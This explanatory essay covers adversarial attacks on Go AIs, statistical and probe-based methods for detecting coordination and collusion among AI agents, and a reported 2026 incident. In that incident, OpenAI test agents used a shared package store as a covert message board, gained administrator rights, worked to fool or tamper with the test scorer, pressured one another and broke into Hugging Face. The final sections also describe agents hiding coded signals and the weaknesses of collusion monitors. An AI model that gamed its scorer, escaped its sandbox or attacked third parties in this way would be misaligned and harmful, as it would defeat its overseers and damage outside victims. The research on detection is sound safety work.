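The humanoids were not especially skilled, so such weaknesses might be limited to weak agents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, a program far stronger than any human Go player.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. They ran the search again and found a completely different attack, in which KataGo let its opponent capture a large ring of its stones. This attack worked in 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move.

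The attackers were poor Go players. They lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo, which beats the best professionals, so the results form another circle. A forecast based on general playing strength would have wrongly predicted that KataGo would beat the attackers.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added practice games that started from ring positions, the researchers themselves put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and they also built a program with a different kind of neural network. New attackers beat all three:

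| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the victim | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions | Tricks the victim into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Further practice, including that trick | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
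| Different network | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The newly trained attacker in the third row won only 4% of its games when the victim examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute. But the victims failed to apply what they had learned to slightly different rings, which people handle easily.

By 2024, a forecaster could have predicted that the next attack would probably involve a ring, and would usually have been right. The two-stone trick would still have been a surprise. As with the food game, the first discovery made related tactics much easier to predict, but not new kinds of tactics.

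Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because an agent that always plays an equally skilled opponent may never explore such positions. Training against more varied opponents might help. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all the policies trained in a two-player game, some against a population of opponents, were harder to exploit than a policy trained in a single-player version.

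Searching for weaknesses in teamwork requires some changes, because an attacker that joins a cooperative team as a partner can always ruin its score by refusing to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the team. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes a way to find difficult partners without this self-sabotage. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) instead searches eleven-against-eleven simulated football for positions where a trained team plays much worse than it could, without needing to train an opponent.

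### What would a fair forecast have looked like?

Baker and colleagues didn't expect box surfing, even though they had written the two rules of movement behind it. The tactic seems obvious once we know which rules produce it, but explaining it afterward doesn't show that it was easy to forecast.

A fair forecast can use only what people knew before training. By 2019, the designers had good reason to expect some exploit of the physics, because Lehman and colleagues had published a collection of similar cases the year before. They could also have expected the hiders to block the seekers' view with objects, and they did predict the forts. They had much less reason to single out box surfing from the other possible exploits.

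A forecast can be good even if it gives each exploit a low probability. If the designers had listed fifty possible exploits and given each a 2% chance, they should have expected about one to appear. We would judge that forecast by the whole list, including the exploits that never appeared, rather than by whether it mentioned box surfing. Atif and Atif's predictions come closer to this standard than the hide-and-seek researchers' recollections, because Atif and Atif fixed their scoring rules in advance and published their failures.

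The designers could also have updated their list during training. The seekers began climbing ramps at about 100 million episodes, which showed that players could leave the ground. It would then have been reasonable to retest every action with a player standing on a ramp, a wall or a box. One of those tests would have been to grab the box and push, about 280 million episodes before the seekers discovered box surfing. This test is easier to think of in hindsight, but the change in the players' behaviour was visible at the time.

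Before declaring the game finished, the designers could have frozen the hiders after the ramp defence and trained new seekers against them. Baker and colleagues report no such experiment, so we don't know whether the new seekers would have found box surfing any sooner. The blocker's tactic of falling over was quick to learn, but a surfing seeker has to complete a series of moves before it gets any reward. If the new seekers had failed to find box surfing after 20 million episodes, they might still have found it after 200 million.

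## How can coordination be told apart from coincidence?

Two agents can act in step because one responds to the other, because both respond to the same thing, or by chance. Records of their actions often don't show which explanation is right, and a standard statistical test is very unreliable when the agents are still learning. Changing what an agent observes and checking whether it acts differently gives stronger evidence. Researchers can also look for coordination in an agent's internal state, but existing detectors for collusion between language models respond mostly to the agents' instructions.

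### Why a high score is weak evidence

A team can score well without any teamwork. Suppose each of two robots has a 30% chance of scoring when it plays alone. If they play together, ignore each other and don't get in each other's way, the chance that at least one of them scores is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

The pair does much better than a single robot only because it gets two attempts. Even a score of 60% could have several explanations, such as passing or opponents who can't defend against two attackers. Comparing the pair with the same agents playing alongside random partners rules out some of these explanations. But a skilled partner is more useful than a random one even if the two agents ignore each other, so it helps to also check how the agents work, as Atif and Atif did with their predators.

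Ratings also can't show on their own whether teammates are coordinating. A team with one strong player and one who contributes little can have the same Elo rating as a team of two average players who pass well. A low score doesn't rule out a strong connection between agents, since two robots will lose every time if one always follows the other to the ball and they collide. When agents are supposed to work independently, their coordination may not affect the score that the designers are watching.

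### Does one agent's past help to predict another's next move?

A more direct approach is to look for influence in the record of actions. Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action beyond what the other's own past tells us. For robots A and B,

T(A→B) = H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ) − H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ, Aₜ)

Here Aₜ and Bₜ are the robots' actions at time t. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome we can predict with certainty. The first term is our uncertainty about B's next action when we know only B's last action, and the second is our uncertainty when we also know A's last action.

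Suppose A decides at random whether to go for the ball, and B always copies A's previous choice. We can predict B's next action perfectly from A's past but not at all from B's own, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0. If B copies correctly only 90% of the time, the transfer entropy from A to B falls to 0.53 bits.

If robots A and B both react only to the ball, but A sees it one step earlier, A's past still helps to predict B's next action. Transfer entropy measures only prediction, so its direction does not show that A influences B.

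Even unrelated agents usually have a transfer entropy slightly above zero in a finite record, because some patterns arise by chance. Researchers therefore need a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the agents had no influence on each other. They usually shuffle A's actions, leave B's in order, and recalculate the transfer entropy. After 200 shuffles, they flag the pair if no more than 9 of the shuffled values match or exceed the real one. If the agents are unrelated and behave the same way throughout, this should happen about 5% of the time (10 in 201).

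### Agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on pairs of agents from separate training runs. The agents could not have influenced each other, so any influence it detected had to be false. They tested 2,000 pairs in each of two games, using 100 seeds. One game was a social dilemma in which each agent decides whether to contribute to a common pot, and the other was a race in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together.

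The test flagged 100% of the pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the race.

The cause was a drift in behaviour over training. The agents began by choosing almost entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random choices to 2%, which is a common way to train them. Suppose two robots, A and B, are in different buildings, and each kicks at random in 50% of rounds in the first half of training and 2% in the second. If we know only that B did not kick in the last round, the chance that it kicks in the next one is 18%. If we also know that A kicked in the last round, the chance rises to 47%, because A's kick makes it very likely that the round was in the first half of training.

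Shuffling A's actions across the whole run spreads its kicks evenly over both halves. This removes the drift from the shuffled data, so the real data look unusual by comparison. The test correctly detects a statistical dependence, but the dependence comes from the training schedule, not from contact between the agents.

The test can report false links even when the agents' drifts differ. When Papadopoulos and Psannis gave each agent a different starting point or rate of change, the test still flagged every pair. When the agents made a constant 2% of their choices at random, it flagged 23.5% of pairs, because learning also changes behaviour over time. For agents that learned with neural networks, the figure was 44%. Ignoring weak results wouldn't help, because the false links were about as strong as many of the real ones.

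The researchers compared three remedies. The simplest is to discard the first 8,000 of the 12,000 rounds, when the agents were still reducing their random choices. Another is to divide the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffle A's actions only within each block. The drift then remains in the shuffled data, so it no longer makes the real data stand out. The last remedy also shuffles within blocks but changes the formula, so that it measures what A's past adds once we know both B's past and the current block. These are the shares of unrelated pairs that the test still flagged:

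| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not reported | 99.95% |
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and account for the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Shuffling within blocks worked in both of the original games. But no remedy brought the error rate down to 5% when four agents were learning in the same social dilemma. Their behaviour often kept changing after the random choices had levelled off. This matters for self-play because several agents normally learn at once.

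Shuffling within blocks can also miss real influence. It detected most of the artificial links that the researchers added between one agent's action and another's next action. But when the influencing agent's behaviour changed slowly over the whole run, it detected 43% of the links, compared with 57.5% when the researchers discarded the early rounds. The slow change remains after shuffling, so the method counts it as background.

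For hide-and-seek, freezing the policies and recording many episodes would avoid training drift, but behaviour also changes within an episode. Hiders move boxes in the first 96 steps and mostly stay put afterwards, so even hiders from unrelated episodes would seem to influence each other. A better null model would replace one hider's actions with a hider's actions from the same time steps of another episode, ideally one with the same arena layout.

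### Many agents produce many false alarms

An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for two robots, but it quickly becomes unmanageable in a large group. A group of 1,000 agents contains

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

If a test with a 5% false positive rate is run once on each of about 500,000 pairs of agents, it flags about 25,000 pairs even when none of them coordinate. If 100 pairs do coordinate and the test finds them all, only about 0.4% of the flagged pairs are genuine. Transfer entropy has to test each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of tests and false alarms.

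A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real links harder to find. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, each test could have an error rate of only one in ten million. The shuffling test would then need about ten million shuffles per pair, since 200 shuffles can't give an error rate below 1 in 201. The correction would also fail if the null model were wrong, as it was in the four-learner games.

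It is often better to narrow the search first. An investigator could test only agents that used the same file, or ask whether anyone in the group is coordinating before trying to find out who. One difficulty with the second approach is that any subgroup of two or more agents might be responsible. There are 11 such subgroups among four agents, and about 10³⁰¹ among 1,000.

Checking repeatedly over time adds further chances for a false alarm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit this risk. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by how much more likely the new observations are under collusion than under honest behaviour. If it raises the alarm only when the score reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long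 it runs. But this guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents behave.

### Measuring a whole group

Testing pairs of agents can miss coordination that exists only in the whole group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for such coordination in a guessing game. Ten language-model agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how large the group is. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

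If all ten agents react in the same way, they may never reach their target. Suppose the target is 500 and their total is 450. Each agent adds 10, which takes the total to 550, then each subtracts 10, which returns it to 450. Their moves match perfectly, but the total keeps passing 500 without stopping there. If only five of them had added 10, the total would have been exactly 500.

One of Riedl's measures asks whether the state of the whole group predicts its own future better than the individual agents do:

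S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here Vₜ is the group's error at time t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

In the loose-ball game, for example, let V be 1 if exactly one robot goes for the ball and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the pairs always send exactly one robot, chosen at random each round. In the other half, both robots go or both stay, also at random each round. The current value of V then predicts its next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. One robot's action alone gives no information about V, so S is 1.

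S can also be negative when agents are closely connected. If two robots always do the same thing, each one's action may perfectly predict the group's future. The formula then subtracts the same bit twice, giving 1 − 2 = −1. So although a positive S is evidence of group-level structure, a negative S doesn't rule it out. Riedl also measured the information that pairs and groups of three jointly provide about the future.

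The study compared three sets of instructions for groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Agents with plain instructions showed group-level patterns over time, but their contributions were poorly aligned. Giving each agent a personality created stable differences between them. When the instructions also told the agents to consider what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews these results, performance improved only when the agents both played different parts and worked towards the same goal.

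Riedl tested the measures against two kinds of shuffled data. One breaks the link between agents and their guesses, and the other shifts the agents' records in time relative to each other. In Papadopoulos and Psannis's games, shifting records in time was no better than ordinary shuffling and still flagged 100% and 98.2% of unrelated pairs. Guesses may also drift as a group nears its target. In further checks, Riedl removed trends from the data and shuffled short blocks, and reports that changes over time alone did not explain the results. Riedl assigned the instructions at random, which makes the comparison between them more convincing than a single measurement.

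### What happens if the teammate moves?

Instead of waiting for informative situations to arise, researchers can create them. In a simulator, they can move a player's teammate, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the player's policy changes. Liu and colleagues introduced a measure of this for their 2019 footballers, called counterfactual policy divergence. In the version for humanoid players, Liu and colleagues define it as

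CPD(π, b) = average of D(π(· | s′) ‖ π(· | s))

Here π is the player's policy, s is a game situation, and s′ is the same situation with object b in a new random position. The object can be the ball, the teammate or an opponent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)) over all actions a

Suppose a player can only pass or dribble. With its teammate on the right, it passes with probability 0.3 and dribbles with probability 0.7. When we move the teammate to the left, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is

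0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53 nats

A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. If the probabilities stayed the same, the divergence would be 0. Moving the teammate from left to right gives 0.58, so the order matters slightly.

The measure is an average, so it can hide dependence that matters only occasionally. If the teammate's position makes a difference of 0.53 nats in one situation out of ten and none in the other nine, the average is 0.053.

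In the 2019 study, the ball's position soon had a strong effect on the players' choices. The effect of the other players' positions levelled off early in training, then began to grow at about 5 billion steps, when teammates started to spread out. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the effect of the teammate's position grew relative to that of either opponent's. Liu and colleagues measured this on players without memory, because a player with memory could act on where it had seen its teammate earlier.

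The humanoid players changed in a similar way. After about five hours of training, the ball's position affected their choices 40 times as much as the teammate's, and 700 times as much as either opponent's. After six weeks, the ball's effect was less than 5 times the teammate's and 10 times either opponent's. The effects of the other players also grew in absolute terms, so a weaker response to the ball does not fully explain the lower ratios.

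This is good evidence that the players took their teammates into account, but it doesn't show that they cooperated. A player that always ran away from its teammate, or always tried to take the ball from it, would also have a high divergence. Early in training, the humanoid players tended to kick away from their teammate in the passing test, so they were already responding to it, but unhelpfully.

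Each humanoid player has a network that estimates its future rewards, and these estimates help to show which way the players responded. Liu and colleagues checked whether the estimated reward from scoring was higher when the ball travelled towards the teammate's side. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training, but by the end it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both the passer and the receiver. By then, the networks associated a ball moving towards the teammate with a better chance of scoring, but only moderately.

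Coordination can also exist without divergence. In the loose-ball game, robot A may have learned always to go and robot B always to stay. The pair succeeds every time, but B's divergence is 0 because B stays wherever we move A. Transfer entropy is also 0 because neither robot's action ever changes. The robots coordinated during training, and their finished policies no longer need to respond to each other.

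Replacing a partner with one from another training run can reveal a convention that the original partners learned together, as in Hu and colleagues' lever and Hanabi experiments. Researchers can also test the response to a particular action, for example by forcing one pricing program to cut its price and watching how its rivals react.

### What the footballers' networks represent

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a player's network. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the game from those numbers. If the predictions are accurate, the numbers contain that information in an accessible form.

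Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used this method on agents that had learned Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to bring the other team's flag back to its own base. They could tell from an agent's internal state whether it was holding the flag and whether it had recently seen its teammate. They also found individual units that responded to important events, including one that became active when the agent's teammate held a flag.

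Liu and colleagues applied the same test to the humanoid footballers. They compared probes that read a player's internal state with probes that read only its recent observations. This comparison matters because the observations already include other players' positions, so a probe might extract a fact that the network doesn't use.

Probes on the internal state were better at telling whether the player or its teammate was closer to the ball and whether the player was shooting, but worse at telling whether the teammate had fallen over. The network had apparently made the facts about the ball easier to read and given less weight to the teammate's fall. Knowing which teammate is closer to the ball helps decide who should go for it, although a player could also use that information just to stay out of the way.

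The players' internal states also contained information about what would happen next. Players whose states allowed better predictions tended to have higher ratings, both within one population and across the different versions of training. But stronger players may simply play more predictable football, so the correlation doesn't show that better prediction made them stronger.

### Reading collusion from several language models at once

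Agents may hide collusion in messages that look innocent, which makes probes of their internal states an attractive way to find it. Rose and colleagues trained probes on a committee task with four language-model agents. In some runs, two of the agents received a private channel for planning and private instructions to push the committee towards a bad decision. The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers combined the four scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9.

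One test of the detectors used a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to another through ordinary table talk, using a code they had agreed on in private. The best detector for each of four language models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations caught only 11 of 20 cases, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee task. However, no single way of combining the scores was best on every task, and someone monitoring a new system wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

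Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more serious problem with earlier tests, in which every colluding agent had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instructions, whatever the agent decided to do. They added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46).

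Training a probe on refusers as well raised its AUROC to 1.00, but the probe may have been relying on an extra sentence in the refusers' instructions stating that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman reran the model on the agents' replies without the instructions and private messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Some of that drop may have occurred because the probe had not been trained on replies without the instructions.

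They also found that scoring a run after the vote can make detection look easier than it is. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. Reading the discussion didn't help much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the option before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to collude. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused still had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original committee agents after the instructions were removed, so the internal state does contain some information about the decision. But when the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, the best version of this probe caught just 45% of collusion attempts. It often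 flagged honest agents that coordinated in private as colluders.

All of these probes need labelled examples of collusion. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) propose a method that works without them. They translate each agent's internal state into words that the model is inclined to produce, then look for pairs of agents that share more of these words with each other than with the rest of the group. On the committee task, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples.

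The method assumes that honest agents have similar roles. When the agents had different jobs, such as a programmer and several reviewers, its AUROC fell to 0.519, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts. The method also needs non-colluding agents for comparison. In a group of four, it can split the agents into two pairs but can't identify which pair is colluding, and if every agent colluded equally, no pair would stand out.

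Molinari and Bettineschi also found words related to deception, concealment or remorse in the internal states of 86 of 100 colluders before they replied. These words appeared in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Because the instructions also differed, the comparison doesn't show whether the words reflect a decision to collude.

Their intervention in the blackjack game gives stronger evidence. The receiving agent had to infer from its partner's table talk whether the card count was "negative", "neutral" or "hot". The researchers swapped the parts of its internal state that corresponded to "negative" and "hot". The agent then read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This shows the agent was using the hidden signal in its internal state, not merely storing it.

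Mohsin and Rahman ran a similar test on the committee agents. Erasing the pattern their probe had learned reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern did not reduce it. But adding the pattern to agents that had refused did not make them collude. The pattern seems to contribute to collusion without being enough to cause it.

Unintended coordination differs from instructed collusion mainly in that nobody has told the agents to coordinate. Probes can detect some goals that don't come from instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal directly into a model, their probe separated its agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But those agents had learned from the replies of instructed colluders. On another team's examples of collusion that arose without instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple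 word-count classifier reached 0.89 on the same examples because those agents discussed their plans openly. Rose and colleagues' detectors transferred partly to collusion that arose on its own, including in an environment where the agents stated their coordination openly in only 2 of 229 cases.

### What each method needs and misses

The choice of method depends largely on what an investigator has access to:

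| Method | What it needs | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Records of each agent's actions, and a null model that preserves any drift | Fixed roles and slow influence; it can mistake a common cause for contact |
| Riedl's group measure | Records of the whole group, and a sensible measure of its overall state | Groups whose members mostly do the same thing |
| Counterfactual policy divergence | The ability to change what an agent observes and read its action probabilities | Fixed roles and rare situations; it doesn't show whether a response is helpful |
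| Replacing a partner | The ability to run the agents again with partners from other training runs | Conventions that all the runs happen to share |
| Probes | Access to every agent's internal state, and usually labelled examples | Collusion unlike the examples; they can mistake an instruction for a decision |

All of these are possible in a simulator, where researchers training footballers can save every action, move any player and inspect every network. Someone investigating a live system may have only the logs, and can't replay a moment with one agent removed unless the system saved enough information to restore that moment. Companies that offer their models only through an online service usually don't share the models' internal states, so outsiders can't use probes on them.

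Logs can provide strong evidence of coordination if they record how information travelled between agents. A log showing that one agent opened another's message and then acted on it is much stronger evidence of influence than a correlation between their actions. Transfer entropy is most useful when no such record exists, but that is also when a common cause is hardest to rule out.

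## How did AI agents that were meant to work alone come to coordinate in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tests, intending each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had the messages and the written reasoning of most of the agents that sent and read them, so they didn't have to infer contact from the agents' behaviour.

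Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying these records. METR published their findings on 26 August 2026, when OpenAI also released its own technical report. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on some dates and counts.

### Separate tests with a shared store

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specific software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal package store. The store didn't keep its users apart, so an agent that looked around in it could see what others had requested.

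Many agents had a reason to look around because they had been given impossible tasks by mistake. It is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is serious enough to give access to the data. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Using a different method, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible.

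These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI let them work longer.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Their common origin may have helped them understand each other. METR's investigators often saw agents immediately grasp messages that seemed to contain too little context.

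### The first message board

Agents had already used the store to communicate before the July tests. OpenAI dates the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. During a training run that day, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note asking anyone who read it to upload the file. The next day, other agents discovered notes like this and began to write their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store.

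OpenAI staff noticed parts of this more than once. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

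On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI investigated the outage and found that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. The company took the store offline and launched a rebuilt version on 6 July. The rebuild erased the messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

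It is less clear how much OpenAI knew about the board when erasing it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it. This fits OpenAI's statement that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or its significance at the time. But the responders to the June alert had already identified the board, so some people at OpenAI knew about it even though those in charge of the repair apparently didn't.

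The repair closed the route agents had used to gain administrator rights. The impossible tasks remained, and agents could still create folders in the store that other agents could see. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### A second board within two days

By about 17:00 UTC on 8 July, agents in the new tests were exchanging messages through the store again. Another agent, which didn't know about these messages, then started the board that most of the others would use. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. After about seven hours of work, it concluded that the task was impossible. It had found that it could create folders in the store, and it reasoned that other agents could read their names, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas.

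METR dates this request to about 23:00 UTC, while OpenAI dates the first message written as a folder name to 16:01. The difference matches the seven hours between when the agent discovered it could create folders and when it made its first request. OpenAI may have dated the first folder the agent created, and METR the first one meant for other agents.

Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 didn't seem to realize that it had started this. It reasoned that many agents must have discovered messaging at the same time.

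The agents began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list because the tool they used to read the store sorted folders in reverse alphabetical order. METR suggests that PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an existing folder whose name happened to start with "zz". Many other prefixes would have worked as well, so this was a convention, like the choice of lever in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Unlike the lever players, a newcomer to the board could read a few messages and copy the format.

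### From questions to assignments

On the first evening, most agents asked questions or requested help. Later, they mainly shared information and ideas. METR sorted the messages posted on the main board between 7 and 13 July by their wording:

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
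| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These add up to 70,288 messages, and the agents also shared at least 5,161 files. Elsewhere, METR counts about 63,000 messages, which matches the table without its last two rows. Another METR count, based on the agents' transcripts, comes to about 110,000, but the investigators expect it to include duplicates and messages that agents failed to post. The raw record has about 1.2 million entries because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

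Some agents that had the same task formed small teams to solve it or cheat on it. Most of the activity soon moved to larger projects, where agents looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. Such a method would help every agent that had an impossible task.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes so that the newcomer could continue the work. The newcomer noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's efforts and decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others.

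This coordinator was influential, but most assignments came from other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. The investigators also picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%.

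### Rules for sharing files and messages

As more agents worked on the same files, they began to interfere with each other, so they developed a few rules. An agent could own a file or a job, which meant others were supposed to leave it alone. It could also post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to object to a plan.

In one case, a team had agreed that only agent B would change a shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

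The rules didn't always work this well. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another asked for a hold, but someone overwrote its work anyway.

The agents also invented personal mailboxes. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list had too many messages. It told others how to leave replies, and its mailbox had 12 entries by 11 July. Later, an agent copied the idea after inspecting another agent's mailbox, and its own eventually received 124 entries. These records let investigators distinguish copying from independent invention, which would be very difficult from the number of mailboxes alone.

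Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

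### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the joint projects required experiments that could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Others produced information only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, too late to help that agent. The agents in OpenAI's tests each had their own task to pass, unlike hiders with a team reward, yet some still volunteered for this work.

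In an early case on 9 July, one agent urged another to try something that might crash its run. The second agent announced the experiment and promised to report back, but it never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

The coordinator later appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Some recruiters applied pressure. When one agent wanted to postpone an experiment it had agreed to, another told it that the results would "save hundreds" and that its own score was already lost. The reluctant agent reasoned that it should keep its promise, although METR isn't certain that it went through with it.

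Many of the volunteers expected to fail anyway. They had seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they had little to lose by volunteering. That doesn't explain why they cared about the results, and it fits some cases less well. One agent that believed itself disqualified still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but others persuaded it to end its run early.

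Their belief about the scorer was also wrong. METR understands that OpenAI's tests didn't check how an agent got its answer. The agents had worked out the answers within hours of starting the board and could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and some sacrificed a task they could still have passed.

Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it decided the risk to its score was too high.

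### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. Agents thought Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of other test runs. On 10 July, one agent found logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them to the board. METR counts two working logins, while OpenAI counts 14.

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July and took private data and code over the next two days. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates their entry to 9 July, but according to OpenAI's detailed timeline, they were searching for logins that day and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July.

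The board made it easy for other agents to join. METR looked at 533 agents that were using it around this time. About 20% had joined the attack before one agent showed that it could get internal data, and more than 90% eventually took part, although some only briefly. They divided the work into "lanes", and a few new coordinators assigned agents to them. The earlier coordinator also made some assignments but was not one of the leaders.

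At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

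| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared tools or logins | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
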